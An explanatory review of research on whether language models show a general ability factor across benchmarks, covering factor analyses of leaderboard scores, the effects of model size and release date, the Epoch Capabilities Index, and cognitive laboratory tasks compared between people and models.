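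"Revealing the structure of language model capabilities" concludes that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. That conclusion is compatible with a strong general factor. By the formula given earlier for the first principal component, 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56 give a component that explains at least 58% of the variance, and rotation spreads this variance over the three factors. The factors also correlate with one another, at 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. Running a second factor analysis on those correlations, as Thurstone did for people, gives a general factor with loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. These figures are rough, because 29 models are very few for this method. The margin of error for the lowest correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual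 standards.

### Larger samples

In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analyzed the scores of all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. He started with 60 subtests and dropped those on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, roughly the score from guessing. The remaining 22 subtests had an average correlation of 0.84, and a single factor explained 85% of the variance. A second sample, 88 models on ten older language tasks, had the same average correlation and the same share of variance explained by one factor.

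In 2024, Ilić and the psychologist Gilles Gignac published a more cautious analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Based on a standard theory of human abilities, they expected four group factors beneath the general one: reasoning with new problems, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. This structure failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor didn't fit well either. They settled on a structure with a general factor for all 12 tests, one group factor combining specialised knowledge with reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Because they adjusted this structure to fit the data, it needs confirmation on other data.

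*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks as background to its own set of cognitive tests. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, with loadings from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The squared loadings average 0.75, so the factor explains 75% of the variance. The benchmarks also included competition mathematics, programming, and tasks that require operating a computer through typed commands, so a strong general factor is not limited to the multiple-choice exams that dominated Ilić's data.

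*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, used the largest sample, 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard. Their scores came from 19 sets of puzzles on topics such as logic, sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns kept five factors.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Variance explained |
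|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 1 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 group | 66% for the general factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Largest factor: 72% of what all five explain |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Kearns's 72% is a share of the variance that his factors explain together, so it would be lower as a share of all the variance. Ilić's 85% and the later 66% are closer than they look. The later study's twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so their first component would explain at least 75% of the variance. The 2024 model assigns part of this to the group factor and the links between pairs.

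### Why the number of factors varies

One reason Ilić kept only one factor is the choice of tasks. Of his 22 subtests, 19 come from a single multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, isn't part of that exam and has the lowest loading, 0.57. When Ilić tried extracting two factors, the second mainly reflected TruthfulQA. With several more tests like it, he might have kept a second factor.

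Ilić also checked whether the general factor depended on the particular subtests. He randomly split 20 of them into two sets of ten, 100 times, and the two sets' general factors correlated at 0.99 on average. Human g has passed a harder test than this, because it is stable across batteries that each contain diverse tests, whereas most of Ilić's subtests have the same format and come from the same exam.

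Burnell and colleagues included tasks that the other studies left out, such as next-word prediction. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do worse on next-word prediction (a correlation of −0.50) but better on reasoning (0.44). A battery of only questions and assignments can't reveal this trade-off.

Testing models of very different sizes can also raise the correlations between benchmarks. The models in Ilić's sample ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.2 among models of the same size, and that size adds an identical component to both scores, with three times the variance of the rest of each score. Across all sizes, the tests would then correlate at (3 + 0.2)/(3 + 1) = 0.8.

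Something similar may have happened in the 2024 study. On its test of American history, the mean score was 65%, the median was 79% and the standard deviation was 31 points. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The scores therefore suggest that one large group of models did well and another did little better than guessing. Any two exams that separate these groups will correlate strongly, even if they rank the models within each group very differently.

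The rule for keeping factors can also decide the result. Three of the rules that Ilić tried gave one factor, while parallel analysis gave two, and he kept one because the two factors correlated at 0.8 and the second made little sense. Parallel analysis also depends on the number of models. In random data, the largest factor explains roughly

(1 + √(p/n))²

tests' worth of variance, where p is the number of tests and n is the number of models. This is about 1.57 for Haznitrama and colleagues and about 1.14 for Kearns. A second factor worth 1.2 tests would probably fail in the smaller study and pass in the larger one. So a bigger sample can produce more factors even when the structure of the models' abilities is the same.

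The studies differ in their headline numbers but agree on a broad pattern. Whenever researchers have tested a wide range of models on a set of question-answering benchmarks, models that did well on one have tended to do well on most of the others. Researchers have not yet settled how many smaller factors accompany this pattern.

### Near-copies

Leaderboard entries are often far from independent, because many are existing models that someone has slightly retrained or merged with others. Psychologists would have the same problem if they treated 500 siblings as 500 independent people. Ilić did not try to remove near-copies in 2023. For the 2024 study, Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and used a clustering program to reduce them to 2,680. Another 265 dropped out, nearly all because they had disappeared from the site. Finally, Ilić and Gignac removed models that had the same number of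 parameters as another and a similar name, which left 591. The results hardly changed at any stage.

Copying every model ten times would leave every correlation unchanged, because each term in the formula would appear ten times. But the margin of error would wrongly shrink by a factor of about three, since the copies add no new information. Correlations change when some model families have many more copies than others. Removing models with similar names only partly corrects for this, because two models with different names may descend from the same parent.

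In a small sample, near-copies of a model can shape a factor. On Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, two models scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above the average, and no other model scored above 1.04. The two, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, are versions of one OpenAI model, both released in 2022, and they account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. The factor may therefore reflect what distinguished one company's product that year as much as a general division between reasoning and other abilities.

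Models with no common parent may still have learned from much the same text. Text that all of them share cannot explain why some score higher than others, but developers differ in how much text they use and how carefully they select it, and some add practice questions in the style of the leaderboard. These choices can raise scores on many benchmarks together and so strengthen the general factor. The higher scores will reflect both real improvement and familiarity with the questions.

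Kearns gives two more reasons to doubt that language models form a population. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the available models change much faster than human abilities do. A factor found in one year's leaderboard therefore describes that year's models, and researchers have to check whether it also describes later ones.

### Model size

Larger models tend to score higher on the general factor. The factor's correlation with the number of parameters was 0.48 in Ilić's first study and 0.54 in the second. In the second study, most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Burnell and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.70 between their three factors and the logarithm of model size.

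Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, it explained 72% of the shared variance, and a curve based on size accounted for 47% of the differences in models' scores on it. He proposed a model that includes size explicitly. In simplified form, with n for the number of parameters,

capability = w × log n + whatever size does not explain

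score = loadings × capabilities + error

He also replaced the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, since a multiple-choice score rarely falls far below chance and cannot exceed 100%. With both changes, the largest factor fell to 41% of the shared variance, and the next two explained 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that scale created the illusion of a single dominant factor.

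Kearns's own comparisons don't support this conclusion well. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The curve had broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. An even split is also compatible with a general factor, as in the rotation example, because his factors can correlate.

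As a more direct check, Kearns also removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts. The average correlation between puzzles fell substantially, from 0.64 to 0.48, but this is still about as high as the average correlation between cognitive tests in people, which *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* gives as 0.45 to 0.50. However, two models with the same parameter count may have learned from very different amounts of text, so training compute could explain part of the remaining correlation.

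Even if model size explained the whole factor, the difference in ability between large and small models would still be real and broad, like the difference between older and younger schoolchildren. But the factor would not show that the abilities are connected in any way other than through size.

### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence", partly because their tests were narrow. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, and none was a good measure of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. Three of the 12 tests were collections of knowledge questions, and scores on these three correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so including them all was close to counting one test three times.

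The average correlation among the 12 tests was 0.73, well above the human figure of 0.45 to 0.50, but test batteries for people usually cover a wider range of abilities. Ilić and Gignac point out that the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence tests are a fairer comparison, with an average correlation of 0.55 to 0.60.

Measurement error explains some of the remaining gap. The models' scores were unusually reliable, with a median reliability of 0.97 (1 means no random error), because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or losing concentration as a person does. For two equally reliable tests, Spearman's correction divides the correlation by the reliability, which raises the models' correlation slightly, to about 0.75. For people, Ilić and Gignac give a published reliability of 0.88 but think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. If the human correlation is 0.575, the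 corrected value is 0.65 with the published reliability and 0.72 to 0.77 with the lower ones. The models' factor may therefore be hardly stronger than people's on similar material.

The other, more fundamental reason for avoiding "intelligence" is that researchers often can't tell whether a language model's correct answer reflects intelligence or achievement, because the models train on enormous amounts of text. Gignac and a colleague had earlier defined intelligence, in both people and machines, by performance on tasks that are new to the test-taker. Achievement is skill or knowledge that comes from instruction and practice. A pupil who solves a type of puzzle they have never seen shows intelligence in this sense, while one who recalls the date of a treaty shows achievement.

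The psychologist Douglas Detterman had raised a similar doubt in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed that experts write a new set of intelligence tests for computers, with two levels. At the first, programmers could supply data and methods to suit the tests, as IBM had done for the quiz. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information by itself, using only the programs it already had, and only success at this level would count as intelligence.

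Ilić and Gignac think current models may partly meet this standard, since developers know not to train models on the benchmarks used to evaluate them. But they add that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases, and they leave the question open.

The general factor doesn't show whether models differ in intelligence or achievement, because differences in achievement also produce a positive manifold, meaning positive correlations among all the tests. Spearman's strongest correlations were between subjects that his schoolboys had studied. If some models have learned more of everything than others, their scores will correlate in the same way. To distinguish intelligence from achievement, researchers need to test models on problems they could not have practised, and compare how the same models do on familiar and unfamiliar versions.

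### Summaries and missing scores

Whatever the factor represents, it is useful for some purposes, such as summarising a table of scores in a single number. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks correlate so strongly that most reasonable weightings would rank the models in much the same order. But the summary covers only what the benchmarks test, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale still applies to the far wider range of goals that a system might pursue.

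The general factor can also predict a missing score. If a model is g standard deviations above average on the factor, the best estimate is that it will be λ × g standard deviations above average on a benchmark with loading λ. The typical error is √(1 − λ²). For GPQA Diamond, with a loading of 0.943, this is 0.33 standard deviations, so the estimate is fairly precise. For Humanity's Last Exam, with a loading of 0.768, it is 0.64, compared with 1 for guessing the average. In practice the errors would be somewhat larger, because g is also an estimate. The calculation also assumes that the model resembles those in the original sample, so it could fail badly for a model trained only on mathematics.

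Burnell and colleagues hope a few well-chosen tasks could replace dozens and save much of the cost of testing. They also suggest using the factors to predict performance on new tasks, if someone knows which abilities those tasks need.

Kearns tested a form of this idea. He left out each of his 19 sets of puzzles in turn and summarised the other 18 by five principal components. He used the weaker 80% of models to learn how these components related to the missing scores, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.47, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone, so the benchmark scores contained much information that size did not. Kearns's own model reduced the error to 1.16, but this further improvement could be due to chance.

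The averages hide large differences between tasks. Predictions from the principal components had an error of 0.09 for questions about a table of penguins, but 10.09 for puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, given the rest of that day's schedule. Both tasks come from the same collection of multiple-choice puzzles, so even a strong general factor doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a particular task.

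## Whether the general factor in AI models lasts and predicts useful work

Psychologists take g in people seriously because it is stable across test batteries and because it predicts things the tests don't include, such as school results, job performance and health. To count as more than a summary of one year's leaderboard, a general factor in AI models would likewise have to persist as models change and predict something besides further benchmark scores.

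### A rise and fall in 39 models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, tracks the general factor over time. Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, because early models predate the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting the older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond. Across those 19 models, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance.

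He then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond, which left 22 models with complete scores.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to all the laboratories then using the same method, training larger models on more data. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the last period. He suggests that they added a second dimension, separating competition mathematics from tasks that rely more on recall.

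The samples are too small to support most of these conclusions. If two benchmarks are unrelated, their correlation across n models will still typically be about 1/√(n−1) in size, positive or negative, which is 0.58 for four models. These chance correlations inflate the first component's share of the variance. For four unrelated benchmarks, that share would typically be about 60% with four models and about 70% with three. The reported shares for the last and first periods, 64% and 79%, are not much higher. Krakauer says that four models allow no significance test, and he calls the second dimension suggestive.

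An apparent error in the paper makes that dimension look stronger than it is. The second component in the last period is reported as worth 1.88 tests, well above the common threshold of 1. But the first component's 64% share of four tests is 2.56, so the two components would add up to more than four tests. The paper's calculation probably divides by the sample size n in one step and by n−1 in another, which inflates each value by a factor of n/(n−1). Correcting for this reduces 1.88 to 1.41, and reduces the first period's second component from 1.24 to 0.83, below the threshold.

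The results for the two middle periods are firmer. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, the first component explained more than 61% of the variance in the second period, or 64% in the third, only one time in twenty. A general factor was therefore present in both periods. It is harder to say whether it weakened between them, because with so few models, the gap between 0.90 and 0.73 is less than one standard error for a single pair of benchmarks.

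Benchmark correlations fall when the models being compared are more alike, just as they rise when very different models are mixed. If general ability has three times the spread of the independent noise in each score, two benchmarks correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If the spread of ability halves, the correlation falls to 2.25/(2.25 + 1) = 0.69, although the skills are related exactly as before. The range of models may have narrowed in this way between Krakauer's second and third periods. The second lasted 13 months and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. The third lasted six months, and average scores on the five core benchmarks had risen from 59% to 80%, leaving less room at the top for differences to show. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising. That is possible, but his data aren't enough to separate the effect of specialising from that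 of a narrower range of models. When he added models one at a time without dividing them into periods, the first component's share of the variance never dropped below 90%.

He also reports hidden trade-offs. After he removed the first component from the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone produces nearly the same average. When five benchmarks load about equally on the first component, removing it amounts to subtracting each model's average, so each model's remaining scores must sum to zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others, and the average correlation comes out near −1/(5−1) = −0.25 even if improving one skill never worsens another. The positive correlations that remained between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) are more informative.

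The paper states that correlations between benchmarks range from 0.42 to 0.96, but it also reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The range covers eight mostly older benchmarks, which form 28 pairs. The 0.04 comes from a different set of six, which form 15 pairs, and only that set includes MMLU-Pro. The paper mixes up the two sets when it attributes 28 pairs to the six benchmarks. Krakauer takes the low figure to suggest that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, and with nine models a correlation of 0.04 has a margin of error from about −0.64 to 0.69.

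### How progress alone creates a factor

Pooling models from different years has a worse problem than small samples. Imagine three generations of models, equal in number, and two skills that have nothing to do with each other within any generation. On both skills the generations average 20, 50 and 80, with a standard deviation of 5 around each average. The averages have a variance of (30² + 0² + 30²)/3 = 600, and the variance within a generation is 25. Across all the models, the two skills correlate at

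600 / (600 + 25) = 0.96

Four such skills would give a first component that explains (1 + 3 × 0.96)/4, or 97%, of the variance, more than Krakauer found. Yet within a generation, knowing which of two models is better at the first skill wouldn't help you predict which is better at the second. Developers could have produced this pattern by working on each skill separately and improving all of them every year.

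Subtracting each generation's average from its models' scores removes the effect, and in this example the correlation drops to zero. Real models aren't released in distinct generations, so researchers usually fit a trend for each benchmark against release date and correlate the residuals, which are the differences between the scores and the trend. If the trend has the wrong shape, some of the effect can remain. For example, if the three averages were 20, 30 and 80, a straight line would miss the jump to 80, and the residuals would still correlate at 0.78.

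Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark's scores. On the five core benchmarks, the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, the lowest at 0.47. So a steady rise over time doesn't account for most of the factor. Uneven progress might account for some of the remainder, and so might model size, because a company can release a large model and a small one on the same day. A cleaner analysis would compare models released within a few months of each other, with similar training compute and with near-copies removed. It would need far more than seven or eight models per period.

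### Benchmarks that imitate paid work

A general factor that survived all this could still fail to predict useful work outside the tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for a link to useful work in a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, using data from 6 July 2026. After exclusions, the data covered 421 model configurations, each a single model at a particular setting, such as how long it reasons. Zhu classed four of the 12 benchmarks as economic. GDPval consists of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of computer tasks done through typed commands. The other two, one of them set in banking, consist of multi-step requests that require software tools. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and the thresholds for passing them in advance, and reported the hypotheses that failed.

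The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor. They don't, because parallel analysis, the rule Zhu had chosen, supported only one factor overall. The first principal component explained 79% of the variance, while the second explained as much as 0.91 of a test, below the required 1.57. Adjusting for release date still left a single factor. When Zhu extracted three factors despite this result, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one of them, but so did two benchmarks classed as academic. One of these, Terminal-Bench Hard, is closely related to the economic Terminal-Bench v2.1, so the two groups weren't clearly separate to begin with.

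In the same three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the date adjustment. This drop of 14.9 points was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set for a large date effect. The margin of error for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so 96 configurations are too few to establish whether the date effect is large.

To test prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their plain average or three factor scores. Zhu estimated the factors separately for each group of test models so that the hidden scores could not affect the prediction.

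| Predictor | Variance explained in the hidden economic benchmark |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

The three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (margin of error 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the mean gives an error of about 1. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks. The three factors increased the error when Zhu replaced linear regression with methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.

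The structural test found one dimension, but the predictive test supported using several. These results are compatible because a second dimension can be too weak to distinguish from noise in a sample of 96 and still improve predictions slightly. The extra information is not specific to economic tasks, since the three factors improved predictions for the eight academic benchmarks by a little more, 0.048 on average.

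For predicting useful work, the 77% matters more than the four extra points. A plain average of other benchmarks predicts much of how a model will do on a new one that resembles office or computer work. Part of that predictive power comes from newer models being better, which doesn't help someone choosing between models released in the same month. The average explains only somewhat more than half of the variation that timing and scale leave unexplained. Zhu points out that the trend over time includes real improvement, so adjusting for date suits comparisons of contemporary models but would hide how far the field has come.

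The predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu didn't run the harder test of hiding all four together. More importantly, all four, including GDPval, are still benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed tests of this kind in February 2026 and expected progress on them to correlate with economic usefulness, but judged the tasks too self-contained to indicate that a system could take over a whole job. Zhu's study has no record of how much of each model's work employers or clients accept, compared across models of the same age, which would be the counterpart of the evidence on g and job performance in people.

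### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers stop looking for a hidden quality. They compare models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often described as a test of intelligence, with their results on two other kinds of evaluation. One is LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and the other is practical tasks such as picking out names and other details from text. The models that lead on the puzzles don't reliably lead on LMArena or the practical tasks.

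They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence testing in AI. "Generality" is the aim of building systems that do well across many tasks. "Stability" is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and "realism" is the belief that an underlying intelligence produces the scores. They argue that evaluation needs only generality, which they define as

generality of a model = its average score over tasks drawn from Q

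where Q is a distribution saying how often each task comes up. Their illustration is a robot that must play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who trains it on only the first two may find that it fails at polo, and an engineer who looks for "athletic intelligence" may be looking for something that doesn't exist. Improving the average over all three sports requires neither assumption. Dhar and colleagues would supplement the average with Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of how sharply success falls with difficulty.

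The robot's three sports are the whole of Q, but nobody can list every task that people will give a language model, so evaluators have to use scores on some tasks to predict performance on the others. Dhar and colleagues prove that testing on n tasks instead of one shrinks the uncertainty about further tasks by a factor of about √n, so sixteen tasks would reduce it to about a quarter. But this holds for tasks drawn at random from Q, so sixteen mathematics benchmarks would be little help in predicting how well a model does office work. Researchers pick benchmarks that are easy to score, and developers train for the well-known ones.

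A result can therefore be extended from tested to untested tasks only if models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. Correlations and factors measure this tendency. Dhar and colleagues are right that it doesn't require a single cause inside the model. Zhu's plain average involves no such cause and is close to their definition of generality, with equal weights on whichever benchmarks the leaderboard includes. It predicted hidden benchmarks well because their scores were so strongly correlated with the others.

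### One score from 39 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the idea of a general factor into a running score for new models. At its launch it combined 39 benchmarks, and few models have taken all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

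C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the known scores.

Two models that took different benchmarks can still be compared if a third model took both. Suppose α is 0.1 for two benchmarks, and a model with a capability of 150 scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The formula then gives the benchmarks difficulties of 140 and 160. Another model that takes only the second benchmark and scores 73% must have a capability of 170, which can be compared with the capability of a model that took only the first. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark scores per model.

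In theory, a ten-point gain on the index means the same improvement anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, disputes this by comparing the index to IQ. Modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals on both scales, so going from 85 to 100 in IQ isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

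When Epoch AI launched the index, five points on it roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon (a measure of how long a task a model can complete) from the evaluation organisation METR, even though METR's tasks were not among the index's inputs. This match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that rise over time, as these do, will agree across several years of models. METR's tasks are also mostly about software. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that recent progress may be less general than its headline numbers indicate, because programming and mathematics are easy to check automatically and so easy to train for.

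### What one score leaves out

The formula gives each model only one capability, so the index can't reveal a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for one with a principal component analysis of the same data. The first component explained about half the variance, less than in Krakauer's or Zhu's data. The benchmarks were also more varied and included video, computer use and a factory-building game. Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

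The second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at long computer tasks and badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch describes two worlds in which a general component would appear. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. The three-generation example above is a contingent world, and its skills correlate at 0.96. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models didn't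 also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. Scores that followed the general component would favour the deep view, though outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on.

Epoch has since added separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty from the general index and re-estimates models' capability using only scores from that domain. These indices can show which models are unusually strong in one domain, although a score may rest on as few as two benchmarks. In May 2026 Alexander Barry of Epoch AI reported that most generations of Claude models had been stronger in software engineering than their general scores implied, and that Claude's shortfall in mathematics seemed to be narrowing. The indices can't show whether models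 are improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because the method scales both to rise at the same overall pace.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The best general score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the six-point gap between Astra's two domains equals about five months of progress. One dimension captures much of the difference between old and new models because that gap is small compared with the 36 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Astra. It captures much less of the difference among the leading models, since the top three general scores were 166, 164 and 162, a narrower range than the gap between Astra's domains. Claude Fable 5.1, second on the general index, scored 167 in software engineering, so a buyer choosing a programming model by the general index would have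 picked Astra, which scored lower in that domain.

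## Cognitive tests given to both people and models

Developers write benchmarks for machines, so the general factor that researchers find in benchmark scores has no direct human counterpart. Researchers can compare how abilities relate to each other in people and in models only if both do the same tasks. Psychologists have many such tasks, and some researchers give them to models and compare the results with human data. Others use the list of abilities from human testing as a checklist of what a machine can and can't do.

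### Thirteen laboratory tasks

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 13 tasks from psychology laboratories as text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from 23 families, such as Llama and Gemma, and had 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit span; n-back; remembering letters while checking sums |
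| Cognitive control | Stroop; flanker (ignoring distracting neighbours); go/no-go (holding back a response) |
| Episodic memory | Learning a word list; recognising studied words; recalling who said what |
| Social reasoning | False-belief stories; beliefs about other people's beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rating confidence in one's answers; betting on them |

The human results come from published studies in which people did the original tasks. Nobody took the text versions, so any gap between people and models could come from rewriting the tasks as text.

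In the Stroop task, a person names the colour of the ink and ignores the word it spells. The models got a written colour label instead of ink. When word and colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. In the 2-back task, participants judge whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Both groups wrongly reported matches more often on "lures", letters that match at the wrong distance, than on ordinary letters. But the models made this error on 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. The models showed the human effect in both tasks, so checking only for that effect would miss how much their errors differed from people's.

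On the digit span test, models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but copying the digits should give nearly 100%. When they had to reverse three-digit lists, models got only 61% right, against 96% for people. The digits were still in their input, so the mistakes must come from something other than forgetting, perhaps trouble following the instruction. On the word-list test, models recalled 13.5 of 16 words in the first round, compared with 7.2 for people, then got slightly worse over the next four rounds while people improved. Psychologists treat the change across rounds as a measure of learning, but the models had nothing to learn because the word list was also still in their input.

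The metacognition tasks show how a test can measure something unintended. When one right answer and one wrong answer were compared at random, people had more confidence in the right one 71% of the time and models 57%, where chance would give 50%. For the 41 models whose answer probabilities Hou and colleagues could use, those probabilities picked out the right answer 76% of the time. The models' stated confidence therefore left out information that their probabilities contained. In the betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B, for example, always bet low even though it was right 87% of the time. When Hou and colleagues changed the labels on the bets, most models kept choosing the same label whatever amount it stood for.

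Many of these models are small. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra Stroop interference shrank to four points, which is within the margin of error, but the extra false alarms on 2-back remained. Larger models were not consistently closer to people.

### Whether the scores group as they do in people

Across the 54 models, the first principal component explained 39% of the variance in the 13 scores and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. After Hou and colleagues removed the part of each score that size predicts, the component still explained 27%.

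By the formula given earlier, 39% across 13 tasks means that the average correlation was at most 0.34. The factor studies of leaderboards found 0.56 to 0.84. Models' scores therefore correlate much less strongly on psychologists' tasks than on benchmarks, and what the scores share is closely tied to model size. No human percentage exists for comparison because no group of people has done all 13 tasks. It might well be low too, since psychologists designed many of these tasks to produce an effect in nearly everyone, and a task on which everyone behaves alike is poor at ranking people.

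Two groups of people did allow a partial comparison: 345 who did five of the tasks and 409 who did three. For each, Hou and colleagues calculated

grouping = average correlation between tasks in the same group − average correlation between tasks in different groups

If working memory and cognitive control are real divisions of ability, this value should be above zero. On the five tasks it was 0.16 for people and −0.02 for models. The difference of 0.18 has an error range of −0.10 to 0.37, so the data are consistent with either a much stronger grouping in people or no difference. On the three tasks, the result depended on how the researchers scored one of them.

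The differences between people and models look larger for individual pairs of tests. Digit span and n-back, both working-memory tasks, correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. The models' scores were very reliable, so random error doesn't explain the low figure. But with 54 models, the margin of error for that figure runs from about −0.20 to 0.34, which includes the human value, and it would be wider if models from one family count as near-copies. Digit span and Stroop, which belong to different groups, show a firmer difference in the opposite direction, correlating at 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people. One guess is that models' scores on both tasks depend on following an unusual instruction exactly.

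Hou and colleagues also tested whether the five groups help predict scores. They first predicted each family's score on a task from its general level on the other 12. Adding its scores on the other tasks in the same group reduced the error by 3%, with a margin from −6% to 6%. Of the 600,600 ways to sort 13 tasks into groups of these sizes, about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' grouping.

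To check whether their test was strong enough to detect a real grouping, Hou and colleagues simulated models whose abilities grouped about as strongly as people's. The margin of error excluded zero in only 26 of 100 simulations, so the unclear gain is uninformative. The ranking is more informative because in 97 of the 100 simulations, no more than 5% of random groupings matched the right one, so 15% would be unusual if models' abilities grouped like people's. This is the study's best evidence that the human divisions don't carry over to models, but it is modest because the researchers added the simulation after seeing their results and took the strength of human grouping from only five tasks.

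### People forget and models misread

Haznitrama and colleagues, whose factor analysis of 156 models came up earlier, ran their own tests on a very small number of people. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use to assess both patients and healthy people. They gave it to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In the spatial working-memory test, players must find all the tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people played it from memory, as is usual, and again with a full record of their moves on screen, which the models always had. With the record, people's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. They blamed their mistakes on forgetting. So most of the test's difficulty for people disappears when they take it under the same conditions as the models.

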